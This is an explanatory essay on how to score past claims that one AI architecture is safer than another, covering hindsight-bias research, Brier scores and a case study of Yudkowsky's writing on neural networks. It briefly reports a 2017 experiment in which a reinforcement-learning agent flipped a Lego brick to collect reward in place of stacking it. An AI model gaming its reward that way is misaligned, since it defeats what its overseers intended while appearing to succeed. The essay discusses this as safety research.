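# How to score claims about which kind of AI is safer, and why hindsight misleads

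## What it means to say that one kind of AI is safer than another

An AI architecture, or paradigm, is a broad way of building artificial intelligence. Programmers may write a system's knowledge as logical rules, train a network of artificial neurons on examples, or wrap ordinary code around a language model so that the combined system can plan and act. People have argued for decades that some of these approaches are less dangerous than others. In 1977 the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden argued that programs should be "intelligible and explicit" to help keep control in human hands. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, took up the same theme in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), which quotes her.

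An architecture claim is a claim that systems of one architecture are, or would be, safer than systems of another, called the comparator. Many claims also carry a condition, such as "provided both are equally capable". Scoring a claim means working out, after the fact, how accurate it was and how much credit its author deserves. Much of this is routine, but the claims are often vague, and in many cases nobody has built the comparator. The scorer also already knows how things turned out, which makes the outcome look more foreseeable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

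### The architectures people compare

In a logic-based program, people write the knowledge and reasoning rules as logical statements, mostly by hand. The axioms of the logic fix what each statement means, and a reader can check the statements one by one. For some of these programs, engineers can also attempt formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets a written specification.

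A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as a disease and its symptoms, joined by links that carry probabilities. Given the values of some variables, it yields probabilities for the rest. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose software turns down black applicants although it has no access to their race. If the software is a Bayesian network, an auditor may discover that it relies on the addresses of people who have lived in poor areas. They write that if it is a complicated neural network, finding out why it turns down black applicants may be nearly impossible.

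A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs score well on a mathematical objective, and inspecting the finished weights reveals little about why the network gives a particular answer. Today's leading AI systems are built on such networks, so people who propose a safer kind of AI often compare it with them.

A reinforcement-learning agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Designers find it hard to write a reward that matches what they want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, describe a 2017 experiment in which researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over instead of stacking it.

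Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini prefer the language agent, which pursues goals by repeatedly calling a language model and acting on its output. A program around the model keeps one or more files of plain sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, goals and plans. In Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, the program records each agent's observations in such a file, and the model then picks out the important ones and drafts a plan for the next day. An overseer who wants to know the agent's goals can open the file.

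A question-answering tool computes and reports but does not act. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasted tools with agents in a 2012 critique of MIRI (then the Singularity Institute), part of which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. In his account, both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it with its likely consequences and some alternatives, and leaves the decision to the user. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which proposes a route but does not drive the car.

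Brain emulation would copy an existing mind instead of designing a new one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a whole brain emulation as a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. Matching outputs is not enough. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style well, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. The technology is a long way off, because no method has yet recorded single spikes from nearly all the neurons of any organism at once.

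The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that emulation is a safer path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, than the alternatives. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists his three reasons: mutual understanding between people and emulations, the inheritance of human values, and a slower takeoff (the passage from human-level ability to something far beyond it). However, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that an emulated person might be less moral than the original, because its surroundings and abilities would be so different. Some authors in that review prefer a halfway option, AI modelled loosely on the brain, because we know a good deal about human drives. But according to Eth (2017), Bostrom ranked this option as less safe than either emulation or AI built from scratch.

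These names overlap because they describe different aspects of AI systems. "Neural network" describes a mechanism, "tool" a way of using a system, and "emulation" where the design came from. A language agent has a neural network inside it, and a Bayesian network can serve as a tool. The claim "Language agents are safer than neural networks" therefore means very little until the speaker specifies which neural networks they mean and how those networks are used.

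"Safer" can also refer to different dangers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini confine their argument to catastrophes in which people lose control of an AGI, and exclude those in which people deliberately use one to do harm. Yum, a critic, objected that the two risks conflict, since better-aligned systems may also serve malicious users better. Kirk-Giannini replied that the central claim concerned loss of control. Both may be right, but a scorer who doesn't record which danger each claim concerns will not notice that they are compatible.

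A safer kind of AI is not necessarily safe. The website Keep The Future Human, which favours tools over autonomous general systems, compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger to explain that tools are not inherently unsafe but are not inherently safe either. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, similarly think that language models differ from the agents in the classic risk arguments but bring risks of their own.

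### Four claims in one sentence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do something useful near the start of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They tell the reader that their title sentence is three things at once, a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it. Few people who recommend an architecture are so explicit, and their sentences tend to hold four claims:

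- People will build this architecture and use it widely (the success claim).
- If they do, it will be safer than the comparator (the safety claim).
- The features that make it safer will cost little capability (the cost claim).
- We should therefore invest in it (the investment claim).

Someone might say, "Rule-based controllers are the future of warehouse robots because engineers can check them line by line, so they will hurt fewer people than neural ones, and they move just as many parcels. We should invest in them." Each part of this claim could turn out to be true without the others.

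Suppose most warehouses adopt rule-based controllers because insurers prefer their documentation. Nobody can really check a hundred thousand rules, and the robots injure more workers than neural ones did and work more slowly. The speaker was right that the controllers would succeed but wrong about everything else. Or suppose the robots injure fewer workers in every trial but move half as many parcels, so no firm buys them and the investors lose their money. Then only the safety claim holds. If the robots are as fast as their rivals, injure just as many people and fail to sell, the speaker was right only about speed. The investment claim can hold even when the other three fail, though for a reason the speaker never gave. The controllers might prove slow, dangerous and unsaleable, while the research behind them produces a checking method that engineers use on neural controllers, and accidents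 fall.

Actual disputes divide along these lines more often than the disputants notice. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes a workshop whose participants judged emulation potentially the most impactful of the neuroscience-based approaches to AI safety, but also the least technically feasible. Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI would, and should, take the form of many bounded services instead of one general agent. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call this model "both descriptive and prescriptive". They accept the safety claim, granting that safety looks easier in Drexler's world, but doubt the success claim because they think a general agent, once someone can build one, is likely to be more competitive.

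Karnofsky's case for tools also combines several claims. He held that an AGI running as a tool could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than one running as an agent, and that people should picture AGI as a tool by default. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* summarises two replies. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that tool AI is not obviously the way people should or will develop AGI. The essayist Gwern Branwen answered that AIs limited to pure computation in support of humans will be less intelligent and less efficient. Even if Branwen is right, tools could still be safer. The question would then be how much intelligence and efficiency people will give up for that safety, a loss that *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international body to build advanced AI, calls a "safety tax".

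Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make all four claims for language agents. They see nothing in principle that stops such agents from reaching AGI, think they are easier to align, call them more capable than rival architectures, and want resources to go to them. If language agents become common, that is evidence for the success claim but not for or against the safety claim.

### What a score needs

Scoring a claim requires a fixed text, a probability, a resolution criterion and an outcome. The text is the claim's wording as published, with its date. The resolution criterion is a rule, written before anyone knows the outcome, for deciding which observations would make the claim true and which would make it false.

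Claims that one kind of AI is safer than another usually omit the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they have not tried to quantify probabilities, although they have tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving as they expect. Karnofsky wrote "I am not highly confident" about one of his premises, which is candid but gives a scorer no number.

The safety claim about warehouse robots could become "There is a 0.8 probability that in 2030, across warehouses that run both kinds, rule-based robots will injure fewer workers per million hours than neural ones." A tie counts as false. If no warehouse runs both kinds, the claim is void and is not scored.

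The standard measure for such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, so anyone whose average score is above 0.25 would have done better by forecasting 0.5 every time.

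The score comes from meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to state a probability they didn't believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 0.8 can expect a score of 0.16 by stating 0.8, and 0.20 by stating 1.

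Brier added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice those of the formula above. Ten sample forecasts in his paper scored 0.19 on his scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who put the chance of rain at 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, which makes 0.19 look good. Weather forecasters can take this baseline from climate records, but I know of no record of how often the AI architecture that somebody called safer turned out to be safer.

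A different quantity, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a warehouse with rule-based robots goes a year without an injury. If those robots are safer than neural ones, such a year has a probability of 0.9; if they are not, it still has a probability of 0.6, because injuries are rare anyway. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the clean year supports the claim only weakly. An observer who started at even odds should move to odds of 3 to 2, which is a probability of 60 per cent.

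### Why people keep score, and in what order to do it

People look back at old forecasts mostly to decide whom to believe now, and claims about which AI architecture is safer come with requests for money. MIRI suggested in 2013 that society could invest disproportionately in transparent methods. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini want new research to focus on language agents rather than traditional reinforcement-learning or supervised-learning agents. The MAGIC proposal would go further and restrict the training of AI by today's methods, though it concedes that substantial empirical evidence for safer architectures is lacking. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) has a separate category, "safety by design", for the search for alternatives to deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks).

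With so little direct evidence, a funder will rely on the applicant's track record. If that record is scored wrongly, the funder will listen to someone whose past success was lucky or misremembered, and may turn away someone whose claim was sound but never tested.

The scorer first recovers the claim's original words, its date, the comparator, the condition and the danger in question. As far as possible, the scorer does this before looking at the outcome, because someone who already has a verdict in mind will tend to read a vague sentence in whichever sense fits it. The scorer then makes the claim scorable by separating the four claims and giving each a probability and a resolution criterion. If nobody built the comparator, the scorer next has to find other evidence of how it would have behaved, or admit that there is none. Finally, the scorer grades the author's failed and void claims as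 well as the successful ones.

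## How knowing the outcome changes the judgement of a forecast

Psychologists have studied hindsight bias since the 1970s. Their experiments deal with wars, diplomacy, medical diagnoses and laboratory findings. Applying their results to claims about AI is an extrapolation, although both involve much the same task of judging what somebody could have known at the time.

### Experiments with and without the outcome

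In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published a set of experiments that a medical journal later reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They gave a probability to each of four outcomes, which for this war were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups also read a sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of these groups read a false ending.

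Students who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using two historical events and two cases from psychotherapy. In all 24, people thought an outcome more likely if they had read that it happened. The increase averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4.

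The ending also changed which facts students thought mattered. According to one sentence in the account, the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read that the British won rated that sentence's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 for those who read that the Gurkhas won and 4.28 for those who read no ending. Similarly, someone who knows that neural networks prevailed may treat a passing remark about faster computers as the most important line in a 1990 paper on AI.

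These results could reflect sound reasoning, since a student told that the British won might infer that they were stronger than the account suggests. Fischhoff therefore asked another 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. Their answers should have matched those of students who really had not known it, but they were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third experiment, students guessed how uninformed students elsewhere had answered, and those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. A scorer's task is similar, because it involves working out how the evidence looked to somebody else who did not know the outcome.

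Fischhoff also tested people's memory of real forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students to give probabilities for fifteen possible results of President Nixon's 1972 trip to China, such as a meeting with Mao, and fifteen more for his trip to the Soviet Union. Some time after each trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their probabilities, and then to say which events had happened.

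Most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. About two weeks after the forecasts, 67 per cent did so, and after three to six months, 84 per cent did. For events they believed had not happened, only 57 per cent remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is little more than chance would produce. According to lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the median answers, a student who had given an event 20 per cent would typically remember about 61 per cent after deciding that it had happened, and about 20 per cent after deciding that it had not. Long shots that came true are therefore the claims most at risk of inflation, and they are also the claims that make a forecaster's reputation.

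The closest case to AI research is a 1977 study by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff. Participants read descriptions of scientific experiments and judged how likely repeat trials were to give the same result as the first. Some knew the first result. The others considered each possible result in turn and judged how likely a repeat would be if the first trial had produced it. Both groups had the same information to reason from, but those who knew the result were more confident that it would recur. By analogy, people who read that a language agent behaved well in one trial may be more confident that it will behave well in the next than they would have been if someone had asked them beforehand what such a trial would prove.

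### How large the effect is

Psychologists usually report the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found similar values for the effect of knowing the outcome. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham combined 122 studies in 1991 and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35. Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies in 2004 and found a *d* of 0.39. With a *d* of 0.39, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 per cent of the people who don't.

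Analyses from 1991 and 2004 disagree about whether expertise reduces hindsight bias. According to Roese and Vohs's 2012 review of the field, *Hindsight Bias*, the 1991 analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias. The 2004 analysis defined expertise more tightly and found no relation. A panel of AI researchers should therefore not assume that their expertise protects them from the bias.

Recent attempts to repeat the original work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a *d* of 0.60. Another entry, FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, records that the same team repeated the Slovic and Fischhoff study with 608 people and found a *d* of 0.40. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preregistered replication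 also titled *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. When they pooled all their comparisons, *d* was only 0.12. FORRT lists another failed replication, from 2024, but its summary is almost word for word that of Seda and colleagues, so it may well report the same data.

The evidence still favours a real effect, because the meta-analyses cover so many studies. But the size of the effect evidently varies considerably with the people and the materials, so subtracting a fixed number of points from a judgement would not reliably correct for it.

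Even a modest shift in how a scorer reads a forecast can change their judgement of it. A forecast of 0.5 that comes true has a Brier score of 0.25. If the scorer reads that forecast as 10.8 percentage points higher, the average shift in Fischhoff's first experiment, the score improves to (0.608 − 1)² = 0.15, and a forecaster who was guessing seems to have had some insight.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

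Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels. Memory distortion ("I said it would happen") means misremembering one's earlier judgement. Inevitability ("It had to happen") is a belief about the world, that events could hardly have gone another way. Foreseeability ("I knew it would happen") is a belief about oneself, that one could have predicted the result, or did predict it. Experiments by Nestler and colleagues suggest that the three levels can vary separately, although Roese and Vohs call the evidence sparse.

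Suppose a researcher wrote in 2016 that reinforcement-learning agents had a 30 per cent chance of proving harder to control than systems built around language. Ten years later she believes that they did, and remembers having said 50 per cent. Fischhoff and Beyth worry about this kind of misremembering. The forecaster concludes that she more or less knew, and never learns how little she could tell from her evidence. She can correct the number by checking what she published. If she wrote only "I have some concerns about reinforcement learning", she has no number to check, and many disputes over what AI researchers meant start from sentences like that.

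Inevitability appears in remarks such as "Neural networks were always going to beat logic-based programs, because nobody can write down rules for the whole world." This may be a good explanation, but it is much easier to produce after the event. Roese and Vohs review research which found that the better the story people can tell about an outcome, the more inevitable it seems, even if the outcome surprised them at first. They also cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people see many possible causes and results when they think about the future, but trace a past result to one or a few causes. When someone scores a claim about AI architectures, this does most harm to their assessment of the comparator, because a scorer who is convinced that logic-based programs were bound to fail will hardly consider how safe they would have been.

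Judgements of foreseeability affect praise and blame. After a system fails, its critics may say that anyone could have seen it coming, while its developers say that nobody could have. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who felt in control of a bad result call it unforeseeable to protect themselves, whereas bystanders gain by claiming that they foresaw it. A panel of only developers or only outside critics would therefore be biased in one direction when judging what the author of a failed claim should have known.

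One success can also make people overrate their overall judgement. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Bradfield and Wells in which people watched a video about a couple and guessed which partner had been unfaithful. Those who learned that they had guessed correctly later rated themselves as better at understanding people in general. Similarly, a researcher who was right once about neural networks may start to think they are a good judge of AI architectures, and funders may think so too.

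### When the outcome is real evidence

Roese and Vohs say that knowledge gained from an outcome is useful for present and future decisions, but can mislead when we judge people who did not have it. Their example is a patient whose tumour is obvious on a recent X-ray. Her doctor should use that X-ray to plan treatment, but that doesn't mean another doctor should have seen the tumour on an earlier X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye.

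Fischhoff and Beyth illustrate justified learning with an urn that holds red and blue balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball five times, putting it back each time. The first four draws give two red and two blue, so the probability of blue on the fifth is 50 per cent. The fifth ball is blue, so the probability of blue on the next draw should be higher. If every proportion was equally likely at the start, the probability of blue is (blue draws + 1) / (draws + 2), which gives 3/6 before the fifth draw and 4/7, or 57 per cent, after it. But a person who said 50 per cent before the fifth draw was right to say so.

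The same holds for an argument about AI. In the warehouse example from the previous section, the speaker argued that rule-based robots would hurt fewer people because engineers can check their rules line by line. Suppose the robots do hurt fewer people, and that this result had a probability of 0.8 if the argument is sound and 0.5 if it is unsound, since the robots might be safer for another reason, such as moving slowly. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, so an observer who gave the argument a 50 per cent chance of being sound should now give it 62 per cent.

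That is a rise of 12 points, about the same as the average distortion in Fischhoff's first experiment. How much someone changes their mind therefore doesn't tell us whether they are learning or biased. To tell, we have to know which question they are answering. The trial may justify a new answer to "Is the argument sound?" but not to "How strong was the case for it on the evidence available at the time?", because the trial was not part of that evidence.

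Evidence about the author's reason can justify a much larger change. Suppose the maintenance logs also record that engineers caught most of the dangerous faults by reading the rules. If, among robots that hurt fewer people, such logs have a probability of 0.6 when the argument is sound and 0.1 when it is not, the ratio is 6. Together the two findings multiply the odds by 9.6 and raise the observer's probability that the argument is sound from 50 to 91 per cent. It is safest to choose these probabilities before the trial, because someone who already knows the result will be tempted to call it just what the argument predicted. After the trial, a scorer can still ask someone who hasn't heard the result to choose them, but such people are scarce for famous episodes in AI, and language models may have read about the result too.

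### How experts defend forecasts that failed

People also defend forecasts that did not come true. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts over about two decades and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts whose predictions had failed often held on to the reasoning behind them. Some said that the event had almost happened, that it would still happen later, or that the condition attached to the forecast was never met. Other defences he lists include blaming an unforeseeable outside shock and claiming to have made the "right mistake", where the expert admits the error but says that the opposite error would have been worse.

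Tetlock found that experts who had been wrong endorsed these defences more strongly than experts who had been right. Any particular defence may be true, but this difference makes them suspicious as a group, because luck, shocks and unmet conditions can produce a correct forecast as well as spoil one.

A forecaster can defend a failed claim by saying that its condition was not met. This defence is legitimate if the condition was in the original text and someone can check it without looking at the outcome. Suppose the claim is "At equal capability, language agents will cause fewer accidents than reinforcement-learning agents." If nobody ever builds two systems of equal capability, the claim is void. If the forecaster adds "at equal capability" only after language agents have caused more accidents, that is reinterpretation. Another test is whether the forecaster would have refused credit if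 language agents had done better while the condition was still unmet. If not, the forecaster is using the condition as an excuse.

Forecasters sometimes defend a forecast by saying that the event almost happened. In 1995, Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by 50.6 per cent to 49.4. A forecaster who had given the break-up of Canada a 40 per cent chance could fairly cite that vote, because it is a public measure of how close the event came and does not depend on the forecaster's own theory. Anyone who had been sure that Canada would hold together should cite it too, and admit to having been lucky. The near miss does not change the Brier score, in which the outcome is still 0, but it is a good reason not to judge either forecaster by that one score. The claim that "the company almost chose our architecture" is weak if the only evidence is the recollection of the people who proposed it.

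When a predicted event has not happened, the forecaster may say that only the timing was off. A forecaster who never gave a date can fairly say that the matter is still open, but a claim with no deadline earns little credit if it comes true. If the forecast did include a date, the forecaster has missed it and should also become less confident in the theory behind the forecast. Suppose the event has an 80 per cent chance of happening by 2025 if the theory is right, and a 20 per cent chance if it is wrong. If the event does not happen by then, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so someone who gave the theory even odds should now give it a 20 per cent chance. The forecaster may propose a new date, but with a new probability that takes the miss into account.

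### What reduces the bias

Telling people to disregard the outcome does very little to reduce hindsight bias. The average distortion was 9.2 points in Fischhoff's second experiment, which gave this instruction, and 10.8 in the first, without it. The difference was not statistically significant. Explicit warnings about hindsight bias also seem to have little effect, so a grading panel should expect hardly any benefit from opening with a reminder to be careful.

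A better remedy is to make people explain how things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs call this "consider the opposite" and judge it consistently effective, although they give no overall figure for how much it helps. In one study they describe, by Arkes and colleagues, physicians read about a patient's symptoms and then learned the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias than the rest, but they still showed some.

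Roese and Vohs recommend imagining no more than two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of ten take the struggle as a sign that nothing else could have happened. An alternative that neatly explains the outcome can also make it seem more inevitable, as "She would have won if she had trained harder" does for a defeat. Tetlock found that experts who imagined alternative histories in detail sometimes made the opposite error, giving them probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent. Someone scoring a claim about logic-based programs might write down two ways in which these programs could have become the standard technology, then two ways in which they could have done so and still proved dangerous.

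People most often recommend written records as the remedy. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues proposed in *The preregistration revolution* (2018) that scientists define their questions and analyses before seeing any results, partly because hindsight bias makes it hard to tell predictions from explanations invented afterwards. But writing a forecast down does not by itself protect the writer's memory. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no forecasts before Nixon's trips what they would have said. For events that they believed had happened, about two-thirds of these students erred upwards, compared with about three-quarters of those who had written down a forecast.

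Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, studied scientists presenting posters at conferences. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports that among the 351 presenters, preregistration had practically no correlation (−0.01) with how expected the findings seemed afterwards. The test is indirect because the scientists chose whether to preregister, and those who did may have differed in other ways, for instance by choosing riskier questions. Still, the result does not support the idea that preregistering a study reduces people's sense that they knew the outcome all along.

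A record helps only when somebody looks it up, because they then don't have to rely on memory and can see whether the claim has changed. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, compared experiments in parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic abilities, and found significant results in 16 per cent of preregistered studies and 46.6 per cent of the others. Much of that gap may come from researchers choosing which analyses to report, which is a different fault from hindsight bias, but people who reread an old AI claim have the same freedom to choose. Even a perfect record shows only what the author said. Readers may still think that the outcome was inevitable, or that the author should have seen it coming.

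In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions and must record their probabilities with dates. The organisers settle each question by a rule fixed in advance and publish the Brier scores. Tetlock helped to run a large tournament for the United States intelligence community from 2011, in which about an hour of training improved participants' scores by roughly a tenth. This shows that training made new forecasts more accurate, but not whether it helped people judge old forecasts more fairly. Tournaments also work best with questions that resolve within a year or so, such as "Will a given company report an accident with its warehouse robots before December?" Settling a claim that one architecture would be safer than another may take decades and require someone to build the rival.

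## Establishing what was claimed at the time

Few claims about AI architectures come from forecasting tournaments. Most come from essays, talks and comment threads, whose authors were arguing with somebody and did not expect anyone to grade them years later. A scorer can reconstruct such a claim in five steps:

1. Find the earliest dated text in which the author makes the claim.
2. Copy the exact words, with enough of the passage around them to show what they refer to.
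3. Collect statements by the same author, from the same years, that point the other way.
4. Note whom the author was addressing, and what the author wanted them to do or believe.
5. Write down each reading that a sensible person could have held at the time, before looking at the outcome.

It can be hard to establish when someone held a view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, recalls in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that in 2002 he was writing a chapter on general intelligence that wasn't printed until 2007. Anyone who goes by the year of printing may assume he still held his 2002 opinions in 2007. An author's recollections are also a poor substitute for a dated text. Yudkowsky admits that people who were present have corrected his memory of this period, and that he isn't sure of the order of events, or even the years.

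Nobody can carry out the fifth step properly for a famous claim, because everybody now knows that neural networks succeeded. It helps to read replies from before the outcome was clear, since they show how readers understood the claim without hindsight.

### Yudkowsky on neural networks

Critics often cite Yudkowsky as someone who said that neural networks would not work. He certainly wrote about them with scorn, but people have read his words in three ways:

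- Neural networks would not lead to AGI.
- People were overselling neural networks with bad arguments.
- Neural networks would be unsafe, because nobody could tell how they reach their decisions.

Only the reading about safety is an architecture claim. The prediction about AGI is a success claim, and the complaint about overselling concerns other people's reasoning.

In "The 'Outside the Box' Box", Yudkowsky made fun of people outside the field who think of neural networks whenever they are asked for a revolutionary idea in AI. He wrote that the idea had been around for three decades and there was "still no general intelligence". The post is dated 12 October 2007 in a list of links under another of his posts, *Cached Thoughts*.

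Yudkowsky's best-known text on the subject appeared on 17 November 2008, according to MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*. He complained that researchers had presented logic and neural networks as the two sides of a great conflict, when they are just two designs among many. The failure of a thousand logic-based programs, he argued, is therefore no evidence that neural networks will succeed. Neural networks had themselves been "failing" to produce real AI for thirty years, but he did not think that this "licenses any conclusions in particular".

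That much alone would suggest that Yudkowsky was attacking an argument. He even praised backpropagation for working well on a wide class of problems. Backpropagation is the standard way of training a network, and it adjusts each weight according to how much that weight contributed to an error. His harshest forecast was about the rival approach, old-fashioned logical AI, which he thought would never become generally intelligent, even on "a computer the size of the moon".

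A commenter using the name of Marvin Minsky, co-author of *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of early networks, complained that Yudkowsky's post was too kind to neural networks and that he had fallen for propaganda. Yudkowsky answered, "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts." A later defender argued that he was only denying that he was enthusiastic about them. A critic replied that he had pointed to his other posts, so the opinion was not confined to that exchange. The critic has the better case, because the other posts are no warmer. In one of them, Yudkowsky wrote that an artificial network resembles a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. He also imagined a builder who expects intelligence to emerge from a network because it is complicated and interconnected like a brain: "And nothing happens. Why should it?"

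Defenders say that this passage, too, is about an argument, because sharing one feature with the brain does not guarantee sharing its intelligence. That is a fair account of the logic. But the critic suggested a useful test, which amounts to estimating a likelihood ratio for each quotation. Someone who expected neural networks to succeed but disliked bad arguments could have made any one of these remarks, but would have been much less likely to make all of them without ever mentioning that expectation.

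Yudkowsky's book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* is the best evidence that he thought neural networks unsafe. He wrote that they are opaque and hard to make transparent, and that their developers were not thinking about long-term safety. His "nightmare scenario" was a world with a catalogue of powerful, mature AI techniques that people could combine into a dangerous AI, but not into a safe one without redoing decades of work. This fear suggests he was not certain that neural networks would never amount to anything.

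People usually date the chapter to 2008, when the book came out, but the Korean translation on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky (2006), *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향*, describes the text as a draft of 31 August 2006. The warning may therefore be older than the jokes, and a careful scorer would compare the draft with the printed version. Another chapter by Yudkowsky, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, was published with a commentary by Colin Allen, who reports that Yudkowsky accuses early believers in intelligent neural networks of "wishful thinking" in it. That chapter and the 2006 draft open with the same warning, that the greatest danger of AI is people concluding too early that they understand it. Yudkowsky probably reused his own text, so a scorer should not count the two chapters as independent statements.

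In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky wrote that a neural network is, if anything, "more analyzable" than a logic program full of symbols that people have typed in, because more of the real work happens on the chip, where he can look at it. He admired a running robot controlled by about twenty artificial neurons, each with its own equation, because its builders knew how the network worked. He preferred systems that their builders understand, whether they use logic or neural networks. Somebody who scores him on "logic is safer than neural networks" is therefore scoring a claim that these texts do not contain. Whether trained networks are less transparent than the alternatives is a separate question.

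By 2023 Yudkowsky expected much more of neural networks. In a TED talk that year he called them "giant, inscrutable matrices" and guessed that AI would surpass humanity after at most two more breakthroughs as large as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman he said he had doubted that deep learning would get from early successes, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, all the way to AGI. According to a commenter who cited the interview, he called this a wrong prediction. An admission deserves more weight than a denial because it does some damage to the speaker's reputation, but he too already knew the outcome when he spoke.

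The texts clearly support the reading that he thought neural networks were oversold. They also support the reading that he thought them unsafe, at least when nobody understands how they work. He never wrote in these passages that neural networks could not lead to AGI, but his tone and his later admission make it very likely that he did not expect them to. It is unclear how unlikely he thought this was, and whether he meant every possible network or only the kinds people were building then. When the researcher Richard Ngo asked him whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI, he answered, "not especially that come to mind", so there is no probability from which to calculate a Brier score.

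### Secret predictions and misremembered ones

One of Yudkowsky's defenders argued that even if Yudkowsky had foreseen what neural networks would become, he would probably have kept it out of his public writing, because he worried that such systems would be hard to make safe. The defender accepted that nobody earns credit for an unpublished prediction, but thought it less obvious that Yudkowsky should lose credit for staying silent.

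A critic replied that Yudkowsky could have published a hash, a string of characters that a program computes from a text. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but when the author releases the text years later, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the author had written the text by the time the hash was published. Yudkowsky could have proved his foresight without encouraging anybody to build neural networks. The critic added that a worried person could also have avoided the subject, whereas Yudkowsky kept bringing it up to mock it.

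A made-up example illustrates why the mocking posts may matter more than the missing hash. Suppose an observer gives a 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky secretly foresaw the success of neural networks, and thinks one in ten people with such a secret would publish a hash. Finding no hash lowers the chance only to about 18 per cent. But if someone with the secret had a 10 per cent chance of writing the mocking posts, and someone without it had a 50 per cent chance, the posts lower the chance from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent.

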